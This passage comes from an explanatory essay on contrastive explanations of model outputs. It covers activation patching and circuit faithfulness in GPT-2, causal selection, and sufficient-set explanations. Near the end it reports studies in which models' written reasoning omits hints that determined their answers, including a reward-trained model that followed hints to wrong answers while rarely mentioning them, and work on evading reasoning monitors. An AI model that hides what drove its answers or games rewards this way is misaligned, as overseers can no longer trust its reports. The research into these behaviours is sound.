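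They tested their methods on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive attributions generally identified the known word more reliably than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the prediction.

The benefit to readers was smaller. In 4,000 trials, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With one type of attribution, their accuracy was 64.0% when the explanation was ordinary and 65.6% when it was contrastive. With erasure, it was 63.1% and 64.6%, respectively. In the half of the trials where GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, even contrastive explanations raised accuracy to only 52.3%, barely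 better than chance.

Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the evidence that counted against them. When the predicted word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. So an explainer who doesn't know which word a reader expected may be able to use a class of foils, such as the female pronouns.

### Directions that separate fact from foil

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the same idea to a network's internal states. They studied classifiers, which choose among a few labels, but language models compute their logits in much the same way. The last internal state is a list of numbers h, and each label has its own list of weights w. The network multiplies h and w item by item and adds up the products to get the label's logit.

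Suppose h is (2, 1, 3), the weights for "attorney" are (1, 3, 4) and those for "paralegal" are (1, 1, 4). The logits are 17 and 15. Subtracting one list of weights from the other gives u = (0, 2, 0), so only the second number in h affects the choice between the two labels. The first and third add 14 to both. The part of h that lies along u therefore contains everything in h that affects the choice:

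(u·h / u·u) × u = (2/4) × (0, 2, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

To test whether information such as a person's gender matters to the choice, Jacovi and colleagues remove it from h and then keep only the part of the result that lies along u. They measure how this changes the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil.

In one experiment, a network classified short biographies into 27 professions. Removing information about gender had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", where it changed the share by 0.80. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. In a separate test, hiding names and pronouns lowered the share of "paralegal" by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". The two methods gave effects of very different sizes, but both effects were largest with "attorney" as the foil. If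 someone asks whether names and pronouns affected the label "paralegal" without naming a foil, the answer could be yes or no, depending on which foil the explainer has in mind.

If removing gender information with the first method makes no difference, Jacovi and colleagues conclude only that the last layer did not use it, since earlier layers may have used it.

Developers often want to explain a model's mistake, and the correct answer is a natural foil. But a text may have many acceptable continuations. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives a rule for choosing one. The researcher goes through the model's ten highest-scoring words and picks the first that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If none would, they repeat the search with a stronger model from the same family. If that also fails, they choose a word by hand.

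A language model's own earlier words also become part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) considers a model that has written "Le chien est" and then predicts "noir". Those three words get most of the credit if they count as inputs, but the credit goes to "black" if only the words in the user's prompt count. The attribution method is the same in both cases, so the explainer has to say which words were eligible for credit.

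### Activation patching, step by step

Attributions like Yin and Neubig's assign credit to words in the input. To find out which parts of the network use those words, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces one of the network's internal states with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt.

The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

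GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Wang and colleagues attributed the model's output of "Mary" mostly to 26 of them. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group uses this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

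1. Run it on the original prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a comparison prompt, such as the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary".
3. Run it on the comparison prompt again, but give one component its saved state from the first run.

The effect of the component is the share of the original result that it restores:

effect = (patched − comparison) / (original − comparison)

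Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the comparison prompt, where "John" is the right answer. If restoring one head raises the difference to −1.4, that head has recovered 2.1 of the 7 points, an effect of 0.3. The researcher repeats the third run for every head.

### What the comparison prompt holds fixed

Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves the grammar unchanged. Both prompts have Mary and John in the first clause, and both need a name at the end. They differ only in which name is repeated, so patching identifies the components that track this difference. A head that detects that a person should receive the drink does the same in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

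Patching can miss a component that is essential to the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching misses any part whose state differs from one pair of prompts to the next but not within a pair. For example, a head might carry the information that the first clause mentions Mary and John. Its state would differ for a sentence about Tom and Anna, but changing "John" to "Mary" in the second clause would not affect it.

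Other changes to the prompt suit other questions.

| Change to the prompt | What is lost | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | Which name is repeated | How does the network keep track of the repeated name? |
| The names become Alice, Bob and Carol | Both original names and the repetition | How does the network find the right name and copy it to the output? |
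| Noise is added to the second "John" | Much of what identifies the word | Which components can restore the answer when the input is damaged? |

Zhang and Nanda found that these choices affect the results. When they changed the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones, or added noise to them, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

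Noise also had side effects. On normal sentences, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they directed 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the result after a change of name, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training. If so, adding noise has the same weakness as testing a lender's model on an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in one job.

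Zhang and Nanda also re-examined an influential claim about where GPT-2 XL, the largest version, recalls facts. Earlier researchers had added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and concluded that recall depends mostly on the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but it was much weaker when they replaced the subject with another, such as the Colosseum. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates such peaks, since they found the opposite for some arithmetic tasks in another model.

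### What the score cancels out

The researcher also has to decide how to score the output. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", partly because it cancels anything that raises all names equally, such as a head that adds 2 to the logit of every name.

| | Mary | John | the | Mary − John | Mary − the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 17 | 13.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 3 |
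| Without it | 15 | 11.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 1 |

The head has no effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", but it accounts for most of the lead that "Mary" has over "the". Zhang and Nanda call such a head important but would leave it out of an explanation of this task. Leaving it out is reasonable when explaining why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", but it may be the most important head in the network for explaining why the model predicted a name at all.

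However, the comparison prompt has to fit the same question as the foil, so changing the foil to "the" is not enough to find this head. The head does the same thing whether the second name is "John" or "Mary", so patching it between those two prompts would not change any score. The researcher would have to switch the head off, or use a comparison prompt that doesn't call for a name, such as one ending "John gave a drink from".

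*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a similar split in a task where Gemma-2 2B has to capitalize a word. When the researchers disrupted information about which word to produce but not about the kind of word, the model's wrong answers were still capitalized. When they disrupted information about the kind of word, the model produced things other than capitalized words.

Probability is a riskier score than logit difference because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. After the second name changes, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads can't lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they used probability. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both, though the logit difference still revealed them.

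### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating (disabling) the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. In this field, "faithfulness" usually means this measurement. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

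Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who surveyed research on human explanation.) They list six choices in any such test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original
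- which positions in the text to ablate
- whether to remove the signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier papers had used seven different combinations.

Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the circuit's score. Ablating every position in the sentence, instead of only those outside the circuit, lowered it. Using values from one other sentence instead of an average generally lowered it too. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did, and others gave scores below 0%.

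Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose the whole network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. They also found that the circuit matched the network's average much better than it matched the network on individual prompts.

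These methods can give different circuits for the same network without any of them being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this with tiny networks whose weights come directly from a known program, so there is no doubt about how they work. One network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing. Setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the second kind of ablation but not the first.

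An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits replaced components' values with values from other prompts, but its answer key assumed that components were set to zero. None of the methods fully matched the key. When Miller and colleagues corrected it, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. For the sentence about Mary and John, they advise ablating with zeros to include the mechanism that determines that a name is needed, and with averages to find out how the network selects the name once one is needed. But Wang and colleagues found that ablating with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average.

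### Circuit evaluation since 2025

The studies by Zhang and Nanda and by Miller and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, and later researchers have responded to them partly by standardizing tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) published *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes a set of comparison prompts for every example because, they argue, the comparison largely defines the task. They note that if a name in the Mary and John sentence is replaced with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name.

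Mueller and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. They score a circuit by the share of the network's logit difference that it recovers, where 0 matches a network with every component ablated and 1 matches the intact network. They do this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. One measure rewards high scores, which suits someone who wants to know what helps the model succeed. The other penalises any distance from 1, which suits someone who wants the whole mechanism, including parts that hinder the model. A circuit that left out the heads working against the right name might score 1.2, which is excellent on the first measure but 0.2 off on the second.

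Fixed prompts make it possible to test methods fairly, but they don't determine which comparison a user needs. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the letter or the content of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Changing the letter traces how a model attaches a letter to its answer, and changing the content traces how it picks the answer.

Papers still differ in the values they substitute during ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros and repeats its main experiments with averages. The choice can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the results from using zeros and from using values from other prompts "disagree completely" about the same neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability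 as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing both the patching method and the way of combining results across examples produced a circuit that overlapped with the typical one by less than 9%.

But some findings hold under different types of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each example. Researchers should therefore check in each case whether a finding depends on the type of ablation.

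Agreeing on a comparison doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in the same small network that each reproduced its behaviour with no error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model sees a sequence, then its beginning again, and has to copy what came next. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, so the models may not handle the groups differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

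Their tests could have found a real difference, because they did find one in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. The researchers also examined a looser test that many others use, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the selected connections. This inflated the circuits' accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

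A circuit can also be sufficient for a behaviour without the network depending on it. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a second test, which replaces the circuit's states with those from the comparison prompt and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. High faithfulness and a small loss in this test would mean that the circuit can produce the behaviour but that other components can too.

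### Naming the comparison in a circuit claim

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. A short claim can include most of this: "On sentences like the one about Mary and John, these 26 heads keep 87% of the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one when we replace the outputs of all other heads, and of these heads at other positions, with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names." The claim "GPT-2 small has a circuit for identifying indirect objects" leaves out the comparison.

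The longer claim states the fact and the foil, the comparison prompts, what the researchers replaced and with what, and how they scored the result. A reader can see that it explains why the model chose one name over the other, but not why the model produced a name rather than "the". The 87% is evidence that the heads are sufficient, so researchers who claim that the network needs them should also report what happens when they ablate the circuit itself. If they tried other reasonable comparisons, they should say whether the same heads ranked highest.

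## Deciding which causes to mention

Choosing a foil shortens the list of causes but seldom cuts it to one. Compared with her friend, the loan applicant lost 30 points on debt and 10 on her time in the job, and gained 8 on income. A loan officer with room for one reason would probably name her debt, because it made the largest difference. Choosing the largest difference is a reasonable rule, but people seem to follow different ones when they explain ordinary events.

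### Is the choice arbitrary?

Philosophers call this choice causal selection, and many have thought it not worth studying. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* quotes a 1973 passage in which David Lewis lists the causes that people like to single out: abnormal ones, ones under human control, ones they think good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about. Lewis wanted to know what makes something a cause at all, and he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

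In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward takes Lewis to mean that selection is too unsystematic to be worth a theory, and argues that experiments have shown otherwise. In the best-known story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, though both do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave this story to 18 students, who tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. The sample was small, but many later studies found the same effect with more people and other stories, and Bebb and Beebee count it among the most robust findings in experimental philosophy. People also tend to pick rare factors over common ones, such as lightning over oxygen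 as the cause of a fire.

These findings don't refute Lewis's main point. Bebb and Beebee note that someone who thinks all causes are equally causes can reply either that people who deny the assistant caused the problem are mistaken, or that they are only leaving out what everybody takes for granted. Woodward adds a case in which rarity makes no difference. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. In unpublished experiments with simulated collisions, people rate the cause that acts first as fully causal and the other as not causal at all, however often each occurs. So rarity seems to affect which of several causes people pick, but not always what they count as a cause.

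Rarity also depends on the comparison group. In an example that Bebb and Beebee retell, scientists from Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is rare, watch a forest fire on Earth and name oxygen as the cause. Likewise, a debt of 12,000 may be unusual at one lender and ordinary at another, so an explainer who wants to mention the unusual cause must first choose which group of cases to compare against.

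### When the outcome needs both causes and when one is enough

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) showed that people do not always favour the abnormal cause. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Some participants read that the detector reacts only when two people are present, and others that one person is enough. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy breaks them in half the versions.

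Participants rated how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first experiment used four stories about broken rules. The second used four about rare events, such as a budget committee that almost never approves requests for computers. The researchers recruited 480 people for each experiment and kept those who correctly answered two questions about the story, which left 426 in the first and 370 in the second. The table shows the average ratings.

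| | Normal cause | Abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, outcome needs both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Broken rule, either cause is enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Rare event, outcome needs both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Rare event, either cause is enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People rated an abnormal cause higher than a normal one when the outcome needed both causes, and lower when either was enough. The lower ratings count against the idea that people name a rule-breaker as the cause simply because they blame him, since blame should have raised Billy's rating in both situations. Blame may still play some part. The rise was smallest in the one story with a good outcome, where a car started, perhaps because people dislike crediting a wrongdoer with something good.

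### A measure of necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues designed a formula that fits this pattern:

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The idea for the formula came from imagining how someone might judge a cause by picturing other ways things could have gone. This person would picture the cause as present about as often as it normally is. Whenever she pictures it as absent, she tests for necessity by asking whether the outcome would have disappeared with everything else as it was. Whenever she pictures it as present, she tests for sufficiency by asking whether the outcome would have followed even if other conditions had varied. The formula treats a forbidden act like a rare event, on the assumption that both come to mind less often.

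If a fire needs both lightning (probability 0.1) and dry leaves (probability 0.9), each has a necessity of 1. Lightning is sufficient only if there are dry leaves, so its sufficiency is 0.9, while the leaves have a sufficiency of 0.1 because they need lightning.

- Lightning: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Dry leaves: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If either the lightning or the leaves alone had been enough for the fire, and both were present, each would have been fully sufficient but not necessary. The formula then reduces to the probability of the cause, which is 0.1 for the lightning and 0.9 for the leaves.

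Older measures can produce the same ranking. One of them, ΔP, is the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without it. When the fire needs both causes, ΔP is 0.9 for lightning and 0.1 for the leaves, and when either is enough, the values are reversed. In both situations, though, ΔP for one cause depends only on how common the other cause is. It therefore predicts that making Billy's arrival less normal would not change his own rating, but in the experiments this raised or lowered it. Icard and colleagues found no earlier measure that fitted all the known effects.

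Their experiments compared only normal causes with abnormal ones. Morris, Phillips and colleagues varied the probabilities in steps in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019). In the first experiment, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. The proportions of green and blue balls each ranged from 10% to 100%, which gave 100 combinations, and 999 people rated how much the green ball caused Joe to win. A second experiment used a game in which either ball was enough to win.

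The main pattern held up. However, when either ball was enough, the rarity of one also affected the rating of the other, although the formula predicts no effect. Morris and colleagues also found curves in the ratings that none of the theories they examined described well. The formula therefore predicts the direction of changes in ratings well but their size poorly. Icard and colleagues also did not test whether people actually imagine alternatives in the way that inspired the formula.

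### What selection is good for

Woodward asks what purpose these habits might serve, since a habit with a purpose is easier to defend and to correct. One possibility is that people want causes that are both necessary and sufficient. He doubts that this explains enough, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's measure also combines necessity and sufficiency. It gives them the opposite weights, and it does not reproduce the preference for normal causes when either cause alone is enough to produce the effect. Anyone who favours the formula by Icard and colleagues still has to explain why its weights are right.

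A popular alternative is that people pick the cause that would be best to act on. For example, a fire may need both a match and dry leaves. Someone who wants to start a fire should bring a match, because there are probably dry leaves on the ground already. To prevent a fire, they could remove either, so the match is at least as good a target for both aims. When two diseases are each fatal by themselves, a health service that wants to prevent deaths should tackle the more common one, which matches people's preference for the normal cause when either is enough. This account usually considers only how often each cause occurs. Woodward points out that it should also consider how easy each cause is to act on, since lightning is rare but hard to produce.

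Woodward also defends an idea he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, that people select causes as if they were making a diagnosis. If two diseases cause the same symptoms and a doctor doesn't know which one the patient has, the more common disease is the better guess. People in the experiments knew that both causes were present, so they would have to be reasoning as if they didn't know. When an outcome needs both causes, the idea requires a further step, because crediting just one of them makes no sense. People might instead ask what usually prevents a fire. Usually it is that nobody has lit a match, so they would pick the match.

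Another candidate is robust sufficiency, the extent to which a cause would bring about its effect in many different circumstances. For example, malnutrition may not kill by itself, but it can kill in combination with any of many infections. Robust sufficiency in Woodward's sense does not depend on how common malnutrition is.

The accounts disagree in the following example. Suppose that 30% of people in a region are malnourished, that ten infections each strike 5% of people independently, and that any one of them kills a malnourished person. When someone dies of malnutrition and a particular infection, the formula gives the infection a value of 0.965 and malnutrition 0.715. But removing that infection would reduce a malnourished person's risk of death only from 40% to 37%, because nine others remain, whereas enough food would reduce it to zero. Malnutrition is therefore the better choice under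 both the best-intervention account and robust sufficiency.

Woodward thinks people ought to select malnutrition here, and suspects that many don't. Doctors filling in a death certificate would very likely write down the infection. He knows of no experiment on such cases, so his claim that people select badly rests on an argument about what they should select and a plausible guess about what they would select. Still, the example is a reason not to build the formula into software and assume that it will produce good explanations. The software may attribute a crash to an unusual input when the lasting problem is a weakness that many other inputs could have exposed.

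In another case, the accounts' predictions match each other but not people's judgments. Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard showed people animations in which a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past blockers and hit it. When both balls got past, the cause people overwhelmingly picked was the ball that a blocker usually stopped, as the formula predicts. When blockers stopped both, stopping either one was enough to keep the third ball from going through, so the formula predicts that people will pick the ball that usually gets stopped. But people picked each ball half the time. The best-intervention account makes the same wrong prediction if people want to prevent what happened. Woodward notes that the account fits the result if they want to make the same thing happen again, since stopping either ball would do. That may be right, but the account is hard to test if the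 goal can be chosen after the result is known.

### Two causes as one reason

An explainer that rates each cause separately and mentions the top two may not choose the pair that people would rate highest. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, found that people don't judge pairs this way. In their first experiment, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% from the first urn, 50% from the second and 95% from the third. The player draws three coloured balls, and participants rate how far each ball, and each pair of balls, caused the win.

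The 356 people whose answers counted rated the ball from the 50% urn highest and the balls from the 5% and 95% urns about equally. But they rated the pair of the 50% and 95% balls significantly higher than the pair of the 50% and 5% balls. Simply adding or averaging the individual ratings would have made the two pairs about equal.

Konuk and colleagues conclude that people treat a pair of causes as a single candidate and judge how much the outcome depended on both together. The pair they preferred, the 50% and 95% urns, is also the most likely way to win. A player gets coloured balls from both of these urns in 47.5% of games, compared with 2.5% for the 5% and 50% urns. An explanation with two reasons should therefore give the pair that scores highest together, which may not be the two reasons that score highest separately.

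### Keeping the largest attributions

Software for explaining models usually calculates an attribution for each feature, sorts the features by the size of their attributions, and shows the top few. This saves space but assumes that the size of a feature's contribution measures how much it deserves a mention, and that the rest can safely be left out.

The fire example compares the first assumption with people's habits. A model outputs 1 for a fire and 0 for no fire. Its two features, lightning and dry leaves, are independent and have the same probabilities as before. The table compares the formula by Icard and colleagues with Shapley values calculated using all the data as the reference, with missing features filled in independently.

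| | Lightning | Dry leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fire needs both: Icard and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Fire needs both: Shapley value | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| Either is enough: Icard and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Either is enough: Shapley value | 0.045 | 0.045 |

When the fire needs both causes, an attribution gives more weight to the one people would pick. When either cause is enough, it weights them equally, although people would favour the leaves. Neither answer is wrong about the model, but two equal bars would give a reader a different impression from a person's explanation.

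The second assumption can do more harm. Compared with people the lender only just approved, the applicant lost 18 points on debt, 10 on her time in the job and 4 on income. A letter giving only the top two reasons would cover 28 of the 32 points, but if she matched those people on both, she would score 57 and the lender would refuse her again. A small contribution can decide the result when the total is close to the pass mark.

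### Sets of inputs that guarantee the output

Some researchers use a logical test instead of a ranking. They look for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output whatever values the other inputs take, and which loses that guarantee if any input is removed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats such a set as an answer to "why this output?" and a minimal set of inputs that could change the output as an answer to "why not another output?"

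Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a small model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" if the text is long, or if it is a follow-up by an unknown author, and "read" otherwise. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, it predicts "read". Being short and starting a new thread are enough to guarantee this prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues state that this is the only such set of features, but under the model's rules, being short and having a known author also guarantee it. Their mistake shows how easily someone who has found one sufficient set can take it for the whole explanation.

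There are also two ways to get "skip" instead, either by making the text long or by making it a follow-up by an unknown author. Every set that guarantees "read" shares at least one feature with every set that could change it. Otherwise, a change could reverse the prediction without altering any feature in the guaranteeing set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets that guarantee an output are the smallest ones that overlap with every set that could change it, and vice versa. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other.

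The test shows, as the attribution did not, that the applicant's debt and her single year in the job are each enough to guarantee a refusal. If each of the three figures can be either hers or her friend's, there are eight possible files, and the lender approves only the two with both his debt and his time in the job. The attribution gave debt three times as many points as time in the job, but if she had his debt and nothing else changed, she would score 59 and still be refused.

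Following people's habits would also be a mistake here. Either cause is enough for the refusal, so people would probably favour the more common one. If half the lender's applicants owe as much as this applicant does and one in ten is as new to the job, the formula gives debt 0.5 and time in the job 0.1. It would be natural for the officer to mention only the debt, but the applicant might then pay off 10,000 and still be refused. If she wants to know how to get her friend's result, the officer should mention both causes.

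Finding sufficient sets is much harder for neural networks. A program can't test every possible picture, and changing two pixels together may reverse the label even if changing either one alone doesn't. Older methods therefore test pixels in sequence, and the order affects how many pixels remain. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

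*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to choose an order for the pixels. For each pixel, its program calculates an upper limit on how far a small change could shift the scores toward a rival label. It frees pixels to vary as long as their combined limits don't exceed the correct label's guaranteed lead. Freeing pixels narrows the remaining possibilities, so the program can recalculate the limits and free more. A slower, exact program called VERIX+ then removes any remaining pixels that the explanation doesn't need.

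The table compares the results with those of VERIX+ alone on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), for two designs of network.

| | Pixels or other inputs kept, VERIX+ | Kept, FAME with VERIX+ | Seconds, VERIX+ | Seconds, FAME with VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 56.7 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 9.3 |
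| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 138.1 |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains in both size and speed as consistent, but their sets were larger on one of the four networks. Even when no feature can be removed from a set, a smaller set may exist. In one of their examples, two features guarantee a label only together, while a third guarantees it alone.

The guarantee also covers only changes of up to 0.05 in each free input for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, so it doesn't show that the remaining pixels would determine the label however the free inputs changed. Within that range, it is far stronger than anything an attribution offers. But a list of 114 pixels is too long for anyone to repeat to a colleague as a reason, and a person who has to pick a few of them must again decide which to mention.

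### Fitting the selection to the reader

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use readers' judgement to shorten the list. Their method collects people's input on a small sample of cases, uses it to predict which of the reasons for a model's output they would consider relevant to the task, and presents those reasons selectively. The input came from the participants themselves in one experiment and from a panel of similar people in another.

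Selective explanations could reduce people's over-reliance on the AI and improve their decisions, but some of the benefit seemed to come from giving the input rather than from reading a better selection. This is perhaps because people who have just thought about what should matter can more easily notice when a model relies on something else.

The method suits a person who wants a model's help with a shared task, but it is riskier for a person checking the model. Many readers would say that a neighbourhood is irrelevant to whether someone repays a loan. If a lender's model penalised some neighbourhoods, a program that hid the reasons readers consider irrelevant would hide the one they most needed to see. For checking a model, it would be better to put those reasons first.

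### How much to show

Even after putting the reasons in a good order, the explainer has to decide how many to give. In 2013, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues published an early experiment on this, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, using a program that recommended music. They varied how accurately the explanations described the program (soundness) and how much of it they described (completeness). More complete explanations helped people understand the program and, surprisingly, seemed more worth the effort of reading. Very inaccurate ones were harder to follow and lost people's trust. The study was small, but it is evidence against the idea that the shortest explanation is always the easiest to use.

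In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight, and saw either its inner workings or only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

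These results conflict less than they seem to. Kulesza and colleagues measured how well people understood a program they had time to explore, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured whether people caught an error while doing something else. More information can help people understand a program but make it harder to notice an error during another task. Models have changed enormously since then, but both findings should still apply because they are about readers' attention, which hasn't changed.

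Later studies haven't found a single best length either. In Winikoff's 2026 study, for example, participants had no consistent preference between short contrastive explanations and full ones. The Federal Reserve's suggested limit of four reasons is sensible for a letter, but none of these experiments tested it. An explainer can often avoid a fixed limit by giving one or two reasons first and the rest on request.

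### When a language model leaves out the deciding input

When a language model writes its own explanation, its output determines which causes are mentioned. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)", but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and did not mention the pattern.

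Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this reasoning mentions what determined the answer. They asked each question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Because the two prompts differed only in the hint, the hint was a difference-maker in Lipton's sense, except in the cases where the model switched by chance.

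Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another test, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of these settings it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

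Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are not a guide to current models. The kind of hint also matters, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out and leave no trace of the hint in its reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the tasks harder in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, so that a model had to reason in writing to use the extra information. The written reasoning then generally revealed what the model was doing. They argue that written reasoning can help catch complicated misbehaviour even if it is an unreliable account of simple influences.

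The loan applicant has more reason to worry about simple influences. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, and a note in her file reads "the branch manager has doubts about this one". The model might reject her application and write three accurate paragraphs about her debt without mentioning the note. An auditor who suspected that the note had affected the decision could delete it and run the file again several times. If the refusals stopped, the explanation should have mentioned the note.

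## Criteria for the right level of description

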